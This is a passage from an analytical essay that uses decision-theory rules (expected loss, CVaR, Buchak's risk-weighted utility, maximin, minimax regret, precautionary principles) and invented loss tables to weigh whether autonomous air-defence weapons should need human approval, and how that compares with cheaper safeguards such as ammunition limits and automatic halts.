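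In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people can reasonably care about being sure of getting something, and that expected utility leaves this out. She describes two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by saying that the second $50 is worth less than the first, which is wrong about Bob.

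Buchak also uses a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. No set of utilities fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires 10 percent of the utility of $5 million to be more than 11 percent of the utility of $1 million, while the second requires it to be less.

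Defenders of expected utility can reply that people who choose this way are irrational, or that the outcomes need a fuller description, since winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million. Buchak instead changes the rule. For a gamble with two outcomes, her risk-weighted expected utility is

utility of the worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse)

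Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², as in Buchak's example, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally.

With the same function, and with each unit of loss counting equally, the human check has a value of

−10,180 + 0.996² × 10,000 = −260

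The machine's value is −10,100 + 0.99² × 10,000 = −299, so the check is better. Squaring *p* halves the value of an even chance but only about doubles the weight of a rare disaster. The check therefore leads by 39 units, compared with thousands under CVaR. With a milder attitude to risk, such as *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.2, the machine would be slightly better.

Buchak doesn't think that rationality requires any particular *r*, so the theory doesn't determine how cautious an army should be. Whether an army may accept more losses on average to avoid a disaster is a moral question. People often confuse the claim that a disaster is worse than its size suggests with the claim that a small chance of one deserves extra weight, and the theory helps to separate them. The first is a reason to adjust the values in the loss table, and the second is a reason to adjust the weights on the probabilities. Someone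 who accepts both has to take care not to count one concern twice.

### Capping the probability of failure

A cap excludes every option whose probability of disaster is too high. It resembles the safety-first rule that the economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952, under which investors choose the assets least likely to leave them below a disaster level. If the army requires the probability of a common-mode failure to be below 0.5 percent, only the human check qualifies. Crews are excluded because their probability is exactly 0.5 percent.

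Caps are easy to explain and to write into a contract, and nobody has to put a number on how bad the disaster would be. But a cap treats 0.49 percent as acceptable and 0.5 percent as unacceptable, although the difference is one failure in 10,000 campaigns. Making failures less severe also doesn't help an option pass. If a redesign reduced the machine's losses from a hundred aircraft per failure to one, the probability of failure would still be 1 percent, and the machine would still exceed the cap unless the army redefined disaster. A cap alone also doesn't limit ordinary losses, so an army needs a second rule, such as lowest expected loss, to choose among the options that pass.

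A cap is also hard to verify. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 600 independent campaigns without a common-mode failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of one is below 0.5 percent per campaign. No army has fought that many campaigns with one system, so most would have to be simulated.

### Why preparing for the worst can remove the human

In the example, an army that minimised the worst possible loss would remove the human operators, even though a human check may seem the right choice for anyone who cares only about the worst case. The worst possible loss is 10,100 with the machine alone and 10,180 with the check.

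The check makes a disaster less likely but no less severe. In 1,000 campaigns, it prevents six of the machine's ten expected common-mode failures. It doesn't reduce the worst possible loss as long as even one failure remains possible, and it adds 80 units for needless overrides and delays. The result would be the same if the check reduced the machine's failure rate from half of all campaigns to one in a million.

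This would reverse if operators also stopped each remaining failure a little earlier. If each one caused a loss of 9,850 units instead of 10,000, the worst loss with the check would fall to 10,030. The operators would then be limiting the damage from failures as well as preventing some of them, and limiting damage is what Scharre wants from human circuit breakers. None of the three options rules out a loss of 10,000, so an army that could not survive one should in any case look for ways to limit the damage, such as giving each battery fewer missiles.

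The statistician Leonard Savage called this kind of rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 (*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, 2022). Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that it makes most sense for someone who has no opinion at all about how likely each outcome is. It therefore makes less sense for an army that has even rough estimates.

Easwaran also compares ways to change the rule. The classic form treats two options with the same worst outcome as equal, even if one is far more likely to produce it. A variant called leximin breaks such ties in favour of the option whose worst outcome is less likely. Easwaran's own version gives infinite weight to the worst outcome but still counts the others when the worst ones are equal. If a failure meant a loss of exactly 10,180 units with or without the check, leximin would rank the check higher.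 But neither change helps in the original example, because the worst outcomes differ by 80 units and that difference outweighs everything else.

### One campaign or many

Averaging results over many campaigns is not generally a sound justification for using expected loss. In "Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers", the economist Paul Samuelson showed that if people who maximise expected utility would never accept a particular favourable bet on its own, they can't rationally accept a long series of such bets. The chance of losing overall may shrink as the series gets longer, but the possible losses grow.

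Samuelson's result holds only if a person would refuse the single bet however much they had already won or lost. Squared losses don't meet this condition, because one more failure matters relatively less to an army that has already lost a lot. If the army squares its total loss over 100 independent campaigns instead of the loss in each one, the machine does slightly better than the check, at about 500 million compared with 524 million.

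CVaR also depends on the period. Over 100 campaigns, the average total loss in the worst 1 percent of cases is about 54,000 units for the machine and 47,000 for the check. The check is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from more than half to about an eighth. The machine would have the lower CVaR only over more than 2,000 campaigns. Real campaigns may also not be independent, since a hidden fault can last from one to the next. Evaluators therefore have to state, before comparing any results, whether a rule applies to a single decision, a campaign or the system's whole service life.

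### When the probability could be ten times too low

All these results treat the machine's failure probability as exactly 1 percent, but evaluators may know it only to within a factor of ten, as with many of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviour. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises presenting exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude". More data may not remove the uncertainty. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes questions that enough data would answer from those where even unlimited data would leave a range of possible answers. The failure rate in a future war is a question of the second kind if all the data come from peacetime.

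CVaR has a useful interpretation here. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure amounts to taking the highest expected loss over some set of possible probabilities. For CVaR over the worst 1 percent, the set allows any outcome to be up to 100 times as likely as the estimate. A 0.4 percent chance of failure becomes 40 percent, and the check's expected loss becomes 180 + 0.4 × 10,000, which is again 4,180. CVaR over the worst 10 percent allows for probabilities up to ten times the estimates:

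| | Estimated failure probability | Ten times the estimate | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone** | 1% | 10% | 1,100 |
| **With human check** | 0.4% | 4% | 580 |
| **Crews alone** | 0.5% | 5% | 800 |

An army that fears its estimates are up to ten times too low can therefore judge each option by its worst 10 percent of outcomes, which leads it to choose the check.

Using too small a share can make the rule favour removing the human when the machine becomes more dangerous. Suppose the machine really fails in 3 percent of campaigns, and the check reduces this to 1.2 percent. The worst 1 percent of campaigns are then all failures with or without the check, so CVaR over that share is 10,100 for the machine alone and 10,180 with the check. The rule now favours removing the human, even though the machine has become three times as dangerous. Expected loss would favour keeping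 the check, because it is 300 units with the check and 400 without it. The share should therefore be at least as large as the highest plausible failure probability.

### Minimising the largest regret

Savage's alternative to the worst-case rule was to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen option and the loss from the option the army would have chosen had it known the true probability. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) calls Savage's rule a reasonable criterion when it is hard to say how likely each possibility is.

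Suppose the machine's failure probability is between 0.1 and 10 percent, the check catches 60 percent of failures throughout, and the crews' failure probability is 0.5 percent. The expected losses are:

| Machine's failure probability | Machine alone | With human check | Crews alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 110 | 184 | 350 |
| **1%** | 200 | 220 | 350 |
| **10%** | 1,100 | 580 | 350 |
| **Largest regret** | 750 | 230 | 240 |

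The machine's largest regret is 750 units, because crews would have lost that much less if the machine's failure probability were 10 percent. The check's largest regret is 230 units, also at 10 percent, and the crews' is 240, at 0.1 percent. The check is therefore narrowly the best choice under this rule.

An army that wants to prepare for the worst now has three rules to choose from, and each leads to a different choice. Minimising the worst possible loss favours the machine, minimising the highest expected loss favours crews, and minimising the largest regret favours the check. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) finds similar conflicts between such rules and concludes that no single definition of the best choice fits every case of this kind.

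Crews do well in the table partly because their failure probability is assumed to be known. If that probability could also be ten times higher or lower, their highest expected loss would be 800 and their largest regret 690. The check would then be best by both measures, with a highest expected loss of 580 and a largest regret of 275. Evaluators who use a wide range for the machine's failure probability and a single number for the crews' give the crews an advantage that the evidence may not support.

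A well-known objection to minimising regret is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody would choose. In the table, this happens if a new law forbids the machine to operate alone. The crews' largest regret falls from 240 to 166, because at a failure probability of 0.1 percent the best remaining option is the check, at 184. The check's largest regret is still 230, so under this rule the army should now switch from the check to crews, even though the law banned only an option the army had already rejected. Supporters can reply that regret is supposed to depend on what was possible. But a government could then change the recommendation by adding an unattractive option to the list, which is a good reason to report the expected losses as well.

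The army can also divide its batteries between options. If it gave about 61 percent of them a human check and left the rest to crews, and losses were split in the same proportion, its largest regret would fall from 230 to about 139. Over time, the army would also learn which arrangement works better.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) applies the rule to records of young male offenders in Utah. Courts confined 11 percent of them. Of those confined, 23 percent did not reoffend within two years, compared with 41 percent of the others. This difference doesn't establish that not confining offenders works better, because judges may have confined those most likely to reoffend, and nobody knows how either group would have done with the other sentence.

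If the state confined everybody, the worst case would be that confinement failed for everyone who had not previously been confined, while release would have worked for everyone who had. The success rate would then be 0.23 × 0.11, or about 3 percent, whereas releasing everybody would have given 0.41 × 0.89 + 0.11, or about 47 percent. The largest regret from confining everybody is therefore 45 percentage points. The same calculation for confining nobody gives 55 points, so minimising the largest regret favours confinement.

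Records of human and machine decisions can have the same gap if the machine handles easy cases and people handle hard ones. This rule does not always favour the option people have tried least, so it would not necessarily favour an untested machine over experienced crews. It favoured the less-tried sentence in Utah only because the usual one failed more than half the time, which left a lot of room for improvement. If crews had handled 89 percent of the cases and been right in 99 percent of them, the same calculation would favour the crews.

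### What each rule requires evaluators to know

The rules differ in how much information they need and in what happens if the failure probability is wrong by a factor of ten:

| Rule | What evaluators must know | Effect of a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss** | All costs and probabilities | Can reverse the choice |
| **Value at risk** | Costs and probabilities near the threshold | Can turn 100 into 10,100 |
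| **CVaR** | All costs and probabilities in the worst share | Manageable if the share is large enough |
| **Expected squared loss** | All costs and probabilities, and how fast harm grows with size | Can reverse the choice |
| **Buchak's rule** | All costs and probabilities, and an attitude to risk | Can reverse the choice |
| **Probability cap** | What counts as a disaster, and its probability | Can make the result meaningless near the cap |
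| **Worst possible loss** | Only the largest cost of each option | None, because probabilities don't count |
| **Largest regret** | All costs, and a range for each probability | None if the range is wide enough |

When evaluators know a probability only to within a factor of ten, the most suitable rules are CVaR over a wide share of outcomes and the largest regret, since both can take the whole range into account. The worst possible loss also requires no exact probability, but only because it ignores everything evaluators know about the probability. A cap on the failure probability can work if the estimate is less than a tenth of the limit. In the example, the estimate would have to be below 0.05 percent, which none of the three options achieves.

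Better measurement can also change the result in the machine's favour. If further tests narrowed the estimate of the machine's failure probability to between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, its largest regret would be 10 units, compared with 50 for the human check. An army that minimised regret would then let the machine operate alone, while one that minimised CVaR over the worst 10 percent would still keep the human check.

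## When giving up average accuracy is justified

A human check that adds needless overrides lowers average accuracy. It can still be the better choice on expected loss alone, without any special fear of disasters, as long as

extra ordinary loss < failure probability × catch rate × cost of a failure

The left side is the loss the check causes through overrides and delays, and the right side is the average loss it prevents. In the air-defence example, the check causes a loss of 80 units per campaign and prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 60 units, so it narrowly fails the condition. It would meet the condition if the probability of a common-mode failure were above 1.33 percent instead of 1 percent, or if a failure caused a loss of more than 13,333 units instead of 10,000.

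Few armies could rule out either. By the rule of three, an army would need about 225 campaigns without a failure to show that the probability of one is below 1.33 percent. The loss from a failure is just as uncertain. The 10,000 units cover the friendly aircraft. Suppose that one such failure in 50 also starts a wider war, with a loss of 1 million units. This adds an average of 20,000 units to the loss from each failure, and the check then prevents an average loss of 180 units.

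The damage caused by the check needs the same scrutiny. If an operator's delay lets through a missile that does 150,000 units of damage in one campaign out of 1,000, the check causes an average of 230 units of damage per campaign instead of 80, which is more than it prevents.

The catch rate matters as much as the other two figures. If reviewers caught only 20 percent of errors, about the rate for inexperienced radiologists given wrong suggestions, the loss from a failure would have to exceed 40,000 units to justify giving up average accuracy. The loss is smaller than that even in the version with the wider war.

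Evaluators can sometimes apply the condition without knowing the failure probability. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, recommends break-even analysis to regulators who know only a range. His example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) is a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it should clearly go ahead. Similarly, the check is worthwhile if the machine's failure probability is anywhere between 1.5 and 10 percent, but not if it is anywhere between 0.1 and 1.2 percent. The decision depends on attitudes to risk only when the range includes the break-even point.

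### How far caution can stretch the condition

With the original figures, the army would give up 80 units per campaign to prevent an average loss of 60. People accept similar bargains when they insure their homes, since insurers have to collect more than they pay out. But if the bargain is bad enough, an army can't reasonably accept it.

Without such limits, avoiding the worst possible outcome can lead to unreasonable choices. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, by the economist John Harsanyi (1975), gives the example of someone in New York who can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but has to fly to Chicago to accept it. Anyone who considers only the worst possible outcome must choose the bad job, however unlikely a plane crash is. The same rule would forbid crossing a street or driving over a bridge. Harsanyi concluded that the rule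 gives sensible advice only when it recommends roughly what expected utility would.

This argument is convincing against the worst-case rule, which recommended removing the human in the air-defence example, but it is much weaker against milder caution. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, also rejects the worst-case rule as unreasonable, but she thinks people may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight. Her rough guess is that the limit is near the point where someone cares about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half. In her formula, this is approximately *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5.

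That guess makes it possible to calculate the most that a human check could be worth in the example, in units per campaign:

| Catch rate | If only expected loss counts | At Buchak's limit of caution |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 20 | 49 |
| **60%** | 60 | 148 |
| **90%** | 90 | 223 |

The check costs 80 units. It is worth having at a catch rate of 90 percent, even for an army with no extra fear of disasters, but not at 20 percent, even for a very cautious one. The army's attitude to risk affects the decision only when the catch rate is between about 32 and 80 percent. Two officers who disagree about the check may therefore make more progress by measuring the catch rate than by debating how cautious to be.

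Caution also causes deaths. Over 1,000 campaigns, the check adds 80,000 units of ordinary losses and prevents six failures that would have caused 60,000. If each unit is a life, the check leads to 20,000 more deaths on average. The added deaths occur a few at a time, when a missile gets through because an operator hesitated, and no single incident is large enough to attract much attention. A common-mode failure would probably lead to a public inquiry, so an army that wants to avoid scandal has a reason to be more cautious than the loss of life would justify.

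### Judging one decision or all of them

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma examines a common argument against caution, that the option with the better average gives better results in the long run. She imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Choosing the second saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects that many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

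The choice looks different to somebody who programs the centre for 100 such cases. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with a probability below 0.5 percent of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks that refusing the gamble would be unreasonably cautious in this case.

The right amount of caution depends on whom the machine acts for, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. A machine that acts for an individual coordinator may be cautious, but one that acts for the designers or regulators who control many machines should maximise the average. Cautious machines will almost certainly save fewer people in total, while machines that maximise the average will make choices that their users would reject, and it seems unfair to hold those users responsible for them.

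Thoma's calculation assumes that the 100 cases are independent. If the same map error or software fault decided all of them, taking the chance would save either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. The designer would then face the coordinator's original gamble with 100 times as much at stake. Even a correlation of 0.1 between cases would raise the probability of saving fewer than 100 people to about one in six.

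It can also take many thousands of cases before the option with the higher average is almost certain to do better. In a variant of Thoma's example, the second accident offers only a 34 percent chance of saving three people, for an average of 1.02. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the riskier rescue would save fewer people than always choosing the certain one about 46 percent of the time. That probability would fall below 1 percent only after roughly 27,000 cases.

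In the air-defence example, the machine alone loses on average 20 units less per campaign than the machine with a check. If campaigns are independent, it has a 55 percent chance of a lower total loss over 100 campaigns and a 74 percent chance over 1,000. The chance reaches 99 percent only at around 10,000 campaigns, which is more than any army will fight with one system.

Thoma's argument therefore works for a battery's ordinary errors, which are numerous and mostly independent. Headquarters should minimise the average harm they cause, even if individual crews would prefer to be more cautious. For common-mode failures, headquarters may have more reason for caution than the crews do, because a fault that causes one wrong shot per crew can cause 100 across all the crews on the same morning.

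Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* warns that a high probability of coming out ahead is also a poor guide on its own. Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such tosses because he was then almost sure to gain. Samuelson objected that few people would take a bet with a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 percent chance of losing a million, even though a gain is more likely than a loss. In any single campaign, the machine alone has a 99.4 percent chance of doing better than the machine with a check. That doesn't justify using the machine alone, because the figure doesn't include how much the army loses in the other 0.6 percent of cases.

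Samuelson also explained that an insurer's owners reduce their risk when they divide the same ships among more people. Doubling the number of ships the insurer covers also doubles its largest possible loss. An army that buys more copies of one system is like the insurer that covers more ships. If the army divides the same number of batteries among several systems that fail independently, its average loss stays the same, but one fault no longer affects the whole force.

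Average accuracy is also a poor guide when a single failure would end the series. Suppose that a common-mode failure would start a war that destroys the country. If the probability of failure is 1 percent per campaign, the country has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 campaigns. At 0.4 percent, it has a 67 percent chance. A country destroyed in its twelfth campaign doesn't benefit from the machine's better performance in the other 88. This is a reason to assign a very large loss to such a failure in the loss table. An army that has done so doesn't need to add further caution for the same reason.

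### When nobody knows the probability

Some failures have no usable estimate at all. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), proposed a narrow rule for such cases, based on the work of John Rawls. As Sunstein describes it, decision-makers should avoid the worst case if three conditions hold:

- They have no reliable information about how likely the possible outcomes are.
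- They care little about the gains they would give up.
- The worst outcome of the riskier option is unacceptable.

Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the probabilities, almost everyone would choose the second. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

Automatic nuclear retaliation comes close to meeting all three conditions. Nobody can reliably estimate how often a warning system would mistake something harmless for an attack over the next 50 years. If a country has submarines that would survive a first strike, it also gives up little by waiting for people to confirm the attack. Air defence usually fails the second condition, because incoming missiles will kill people if the army waits.

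Among the objections Sunstein considers is that the second condition may make the proposal trivial. If people lose almost nothing by avoiding a disaster, the advice is obvious, but in most real disputes they would lose a great deal. He doesn't accept the standard complaint that the worst-case rule assumes an infinite fear of risk, since it depends on people knowing the probabilities. He thinks the strongest objection is that complete ignorance is rare. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without any probabilities. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein says the worst-case rule is generally a terrible idea for regulation but attractive in a few circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

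Precaution can also paralyse. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that because there are risks on all sides, demanding precaution everywhere ends up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". An air-defence battery without a human check might start a war by shooting down a foreign airliner, but one with a check might let a missile hit a capital city, and the government might then retaliate against the wrong country. Applied to each danger separately, precaution seems to rule out both arrangements.

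Expected loss has a similar weakness when probabilities are tiny. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance per campaign, the check in the example is justified if the failure would cause a loss of more than about 133 million units. Anyone arguing for or against keeping the human can imagine a loss that large. Evaluators can guard against this by asking both sides to name a realistic cause or a precedent for the failure. Shooting down a friendly aircraft easily meets this test because Patriot batteries have done it.

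Philosophers still disagree about the basis for precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's single principle and argues that a handful of separate precautionary practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that extra attention to bad outcomes is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If unknown probabilities are the only reason for caution, an army can drop it once tests have produced good estimates of them. Giving bad outcomes extra weight justifies some caution even then.

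### People who did not choose the risk

Buchak also argues that people deciding for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Airline passengers have not agreed to fly past an automated battery, so on this principle the army should decide as a very cautious passenger would.

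This argument supports the check less often than it seems to. Suppose a million people live near the batteries, only their lives are at stake, and both kinds of error threaten all of them equally. Each person's chance of dying is then the expected number of deaths divided by a million. However cautious the residents are, they will want that chance to be as low as possible, so they should all prefer the machine alone if it kills fewer people on average. Buchak's own formula gives the same result, because under it a gamble with only two outcomes always improves when the better outcome becomes more likely.

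The principle favours the check if the two kinds of error threaten different people. If the ordinary errors mostly waste interceptors or endanger soldiers, while a common-mode failure kills airline passengers, a passenger has good reason to want the check even if total losses rise. The law of war also treats these groups differently. Lewis (2018) explains in *AI and Autonomy in War* that it requires armed forces to weigh the risk to the mission against the risk to noncombatants in every action. The principle also favours the check if a disaster would harm the survivors too, for example by starting a war.

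Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human to make the decision to kill, regardless of accuracy. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of that decision, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Heller replies that people do make the decision, because an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people chose. Someone who agrees with Heyns can still insist that a person should consider each case afresh, but giving a person 20 seconds to confirm that a target is male would hardly satisfy that demand.

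Heller is more persuaded by a different objection: weapons that save soldiers' lives make it easier for democracies to go to war. He adds that most weapons of the past century had the same effect. This could matter a great deal when comparing losses. If machines cause 10 percent fewer deaths per campaign but lead to 20 percent more campaigns, total deaths rise by 8 percent. Requiring a person to approve the shots would probably not change that, since that person may be safe in a bunker.

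### Cheaper ways to limit a disaster

International law has not settled how closely people must control these weapons. ThePrint reported that a draft text in the Geneva talks asked for "context appropriate human judgment and control". That phrase leaves open whether a person has to approve each shot. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Armies can therefore still choose among many safeguards, and requiring a person to approve every shot is one of the most demanding.

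Lewis warns against choosing safeguards before identifying the main risks. In 2007, the new chief executive of the oil company BP made safety the top priority, and new rules required staff to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling for BP. If the main danger to an air-defence force is a faulty software update, a person who approves individual shots may be guarding against a lesser risk.

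A safeguard can prevent failures or make each one smaller. The break-even condition covers both if the catch rate is replaced by the share of the loss from failures that the safeguard prevents. Catching 60 percent of failures and making every failure 60 percent smaller reduce the average loss by the same amount. But making every failure smaller also lowers the worst possible loss, which the human check in the example did not do.

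These invented figures extend the example:

| | Ordinary losses | Average loss from failures | Expected loss | Worst campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone** | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10,100 |
| **Human approves every shot** | 180 | 40 | 220 | 10,180 |
| **Human approves only shots near civil air routes** | 104 | 70 | 174 | 10,104 |
| **Automatic halt** | 120 | 40 | 160 | 4,120 |
| **Ammunition limit** | 115 | 25 | 140 | 2,615 |

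The third row assumes that one shot in 20 is near a civil air route, so the loss from checking is 4 units instead of 80. It also assumes that half of the common-mode failures involve such shots and that operators catch 60 percent of those failures. They might catch more, because errors would make up a larger share of the cases they see. The rule for when a person must check a shot must not depend on the machine's own identification of the target, because a machine that has mistaken an airliner for a missile won't trigger a check meant for airliners. The contact's position is a safer trigger, provided that the machine doesn't get it from the same faulty data.

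An automatic halt works like the circuit breakers that American regulators introduced after the flash crash, which stop trading when prices plunge. It could stop the force's batteries from firing whenever they launch missiles faster than any plausible attack would require. An enemy who learns about the halt might trigger it with a swarm of cheap drones just before the real attack. The halt should therefore hand control to the crews rather than switch off the defences, and evaluators should include this tactic in their deception trials.

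The ammunition limit lets each battery fire a quarter of its missiles before a person has to release more. In the example, a failure then causes a loss of 2,500 units instead of 10,000. An enemy might use decoys to exhaust the allowance, which is one reason the limit adds 15 units of ordinary losses.

Physical limits on a weapon have an advantage over software limits because they still work when the software fails. For example, a launcher that holds four missiles cannot fire a fifth. Scharre noted in Defense One that a remote "kill switch" helps only if the communications link works and the malfunctioning weapon still responds to commands. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crews could disable the system because they were sitting next to it.

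Limits on area and duration work in a similar way for weapons that search for their own targets. If an army cuts the flight time of such a weapon from 150 minutes to 15, the weapon searches about a tenth of the area and is about a tenth as likely to come across a friendly radar. The situation also has less time to change after launch. The weapon will find fewer enemy radars too, so the army may have to launch ten times as many weapons. Even then, people choose an area for each launch and can stop launching after the first report of a mistake.

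More safeguards do not always make a system safer. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws on research into accidents in complex, "tightly coupled" systems, where trouble in one part immediately affects the next. Multiple backups did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon explosion or the loss of two space shuttles. UNIDIR concludes that pairing people with machines isn't enough to prevent accidents, partly because more automation can leave operators struggling to understand what the system is doing. These findings favour simple limits that loosen the links between parts, such as installing a software update in a few batteries several weeks before the rest.

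### Where the trade is worth making

An army should set these limits before it decides on a human check, because they reduce what the check can add. With the ammunition limit in place, a person who approved every shot would prevent an average loss of only 15 units per campaign but cause a loss of 80. Even at Buchak's limit of caution, the benefit would be worth only 37 units. An army that compared only the machine with and without a human, and didn't consider the limits, might give up accuracy for no good reason.

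The limits do little when a single act is the disaster, such as a missile fired at an airliner. Accepting lower average accuracy for the sake of a human check is justified in such cases if:

- Evaluators have measured how often operators catch this severe error, at real speed and on the real display, and the check is still worth its cost at the low end of the plausible range.
- The cost of the check includes the severe losses that delay can cause, as well as wasted interceptors.
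- No cheaper safeguard would prevent most of the same harm.

These conditions are enough to justify the check if it prevents more loss than it adds. Otherwise, the army also needs a reason for extra caution. For example, a failure could affect many copies of the machine at once, be impossible to repair, or harm people who gain nothing from the machine's accuracy. The extra loss should be no more than a very cautious but reasonable person would accept.

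Giving up average accuracy is not justified when the errors are independent, the harm is deaths, and the same people face both kinds of error equally. The option with fewer expected deaths is then better for everyone, and preferring human decisions only leads to more deaths. Giving up accuracy is also unjustified when the machine alone makes fewer severe errors than the machine and human together, or when the argument for a human check depends on how often the human catches the machine's errors and nobody has measured this.

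A single warship may need automatic firing for one weapon and human approval for another. Its last line of defence is often an automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles seconds before they hit. The gun has a short range and little ammunition, and a sailor who had to approve each burst would catch few errors and let more missiles through. The ship's own long-range missiles can hit an airliner many miles away, but the crew often has minutes to check a radio call or a flight schedule before launching. If trials show that the crew uses those minutes to catch misidentified airliners, the navy should require crew approval for the long-range missiles, even though it is slower and somewhat less accurate on average, and leave the gun on automatic.
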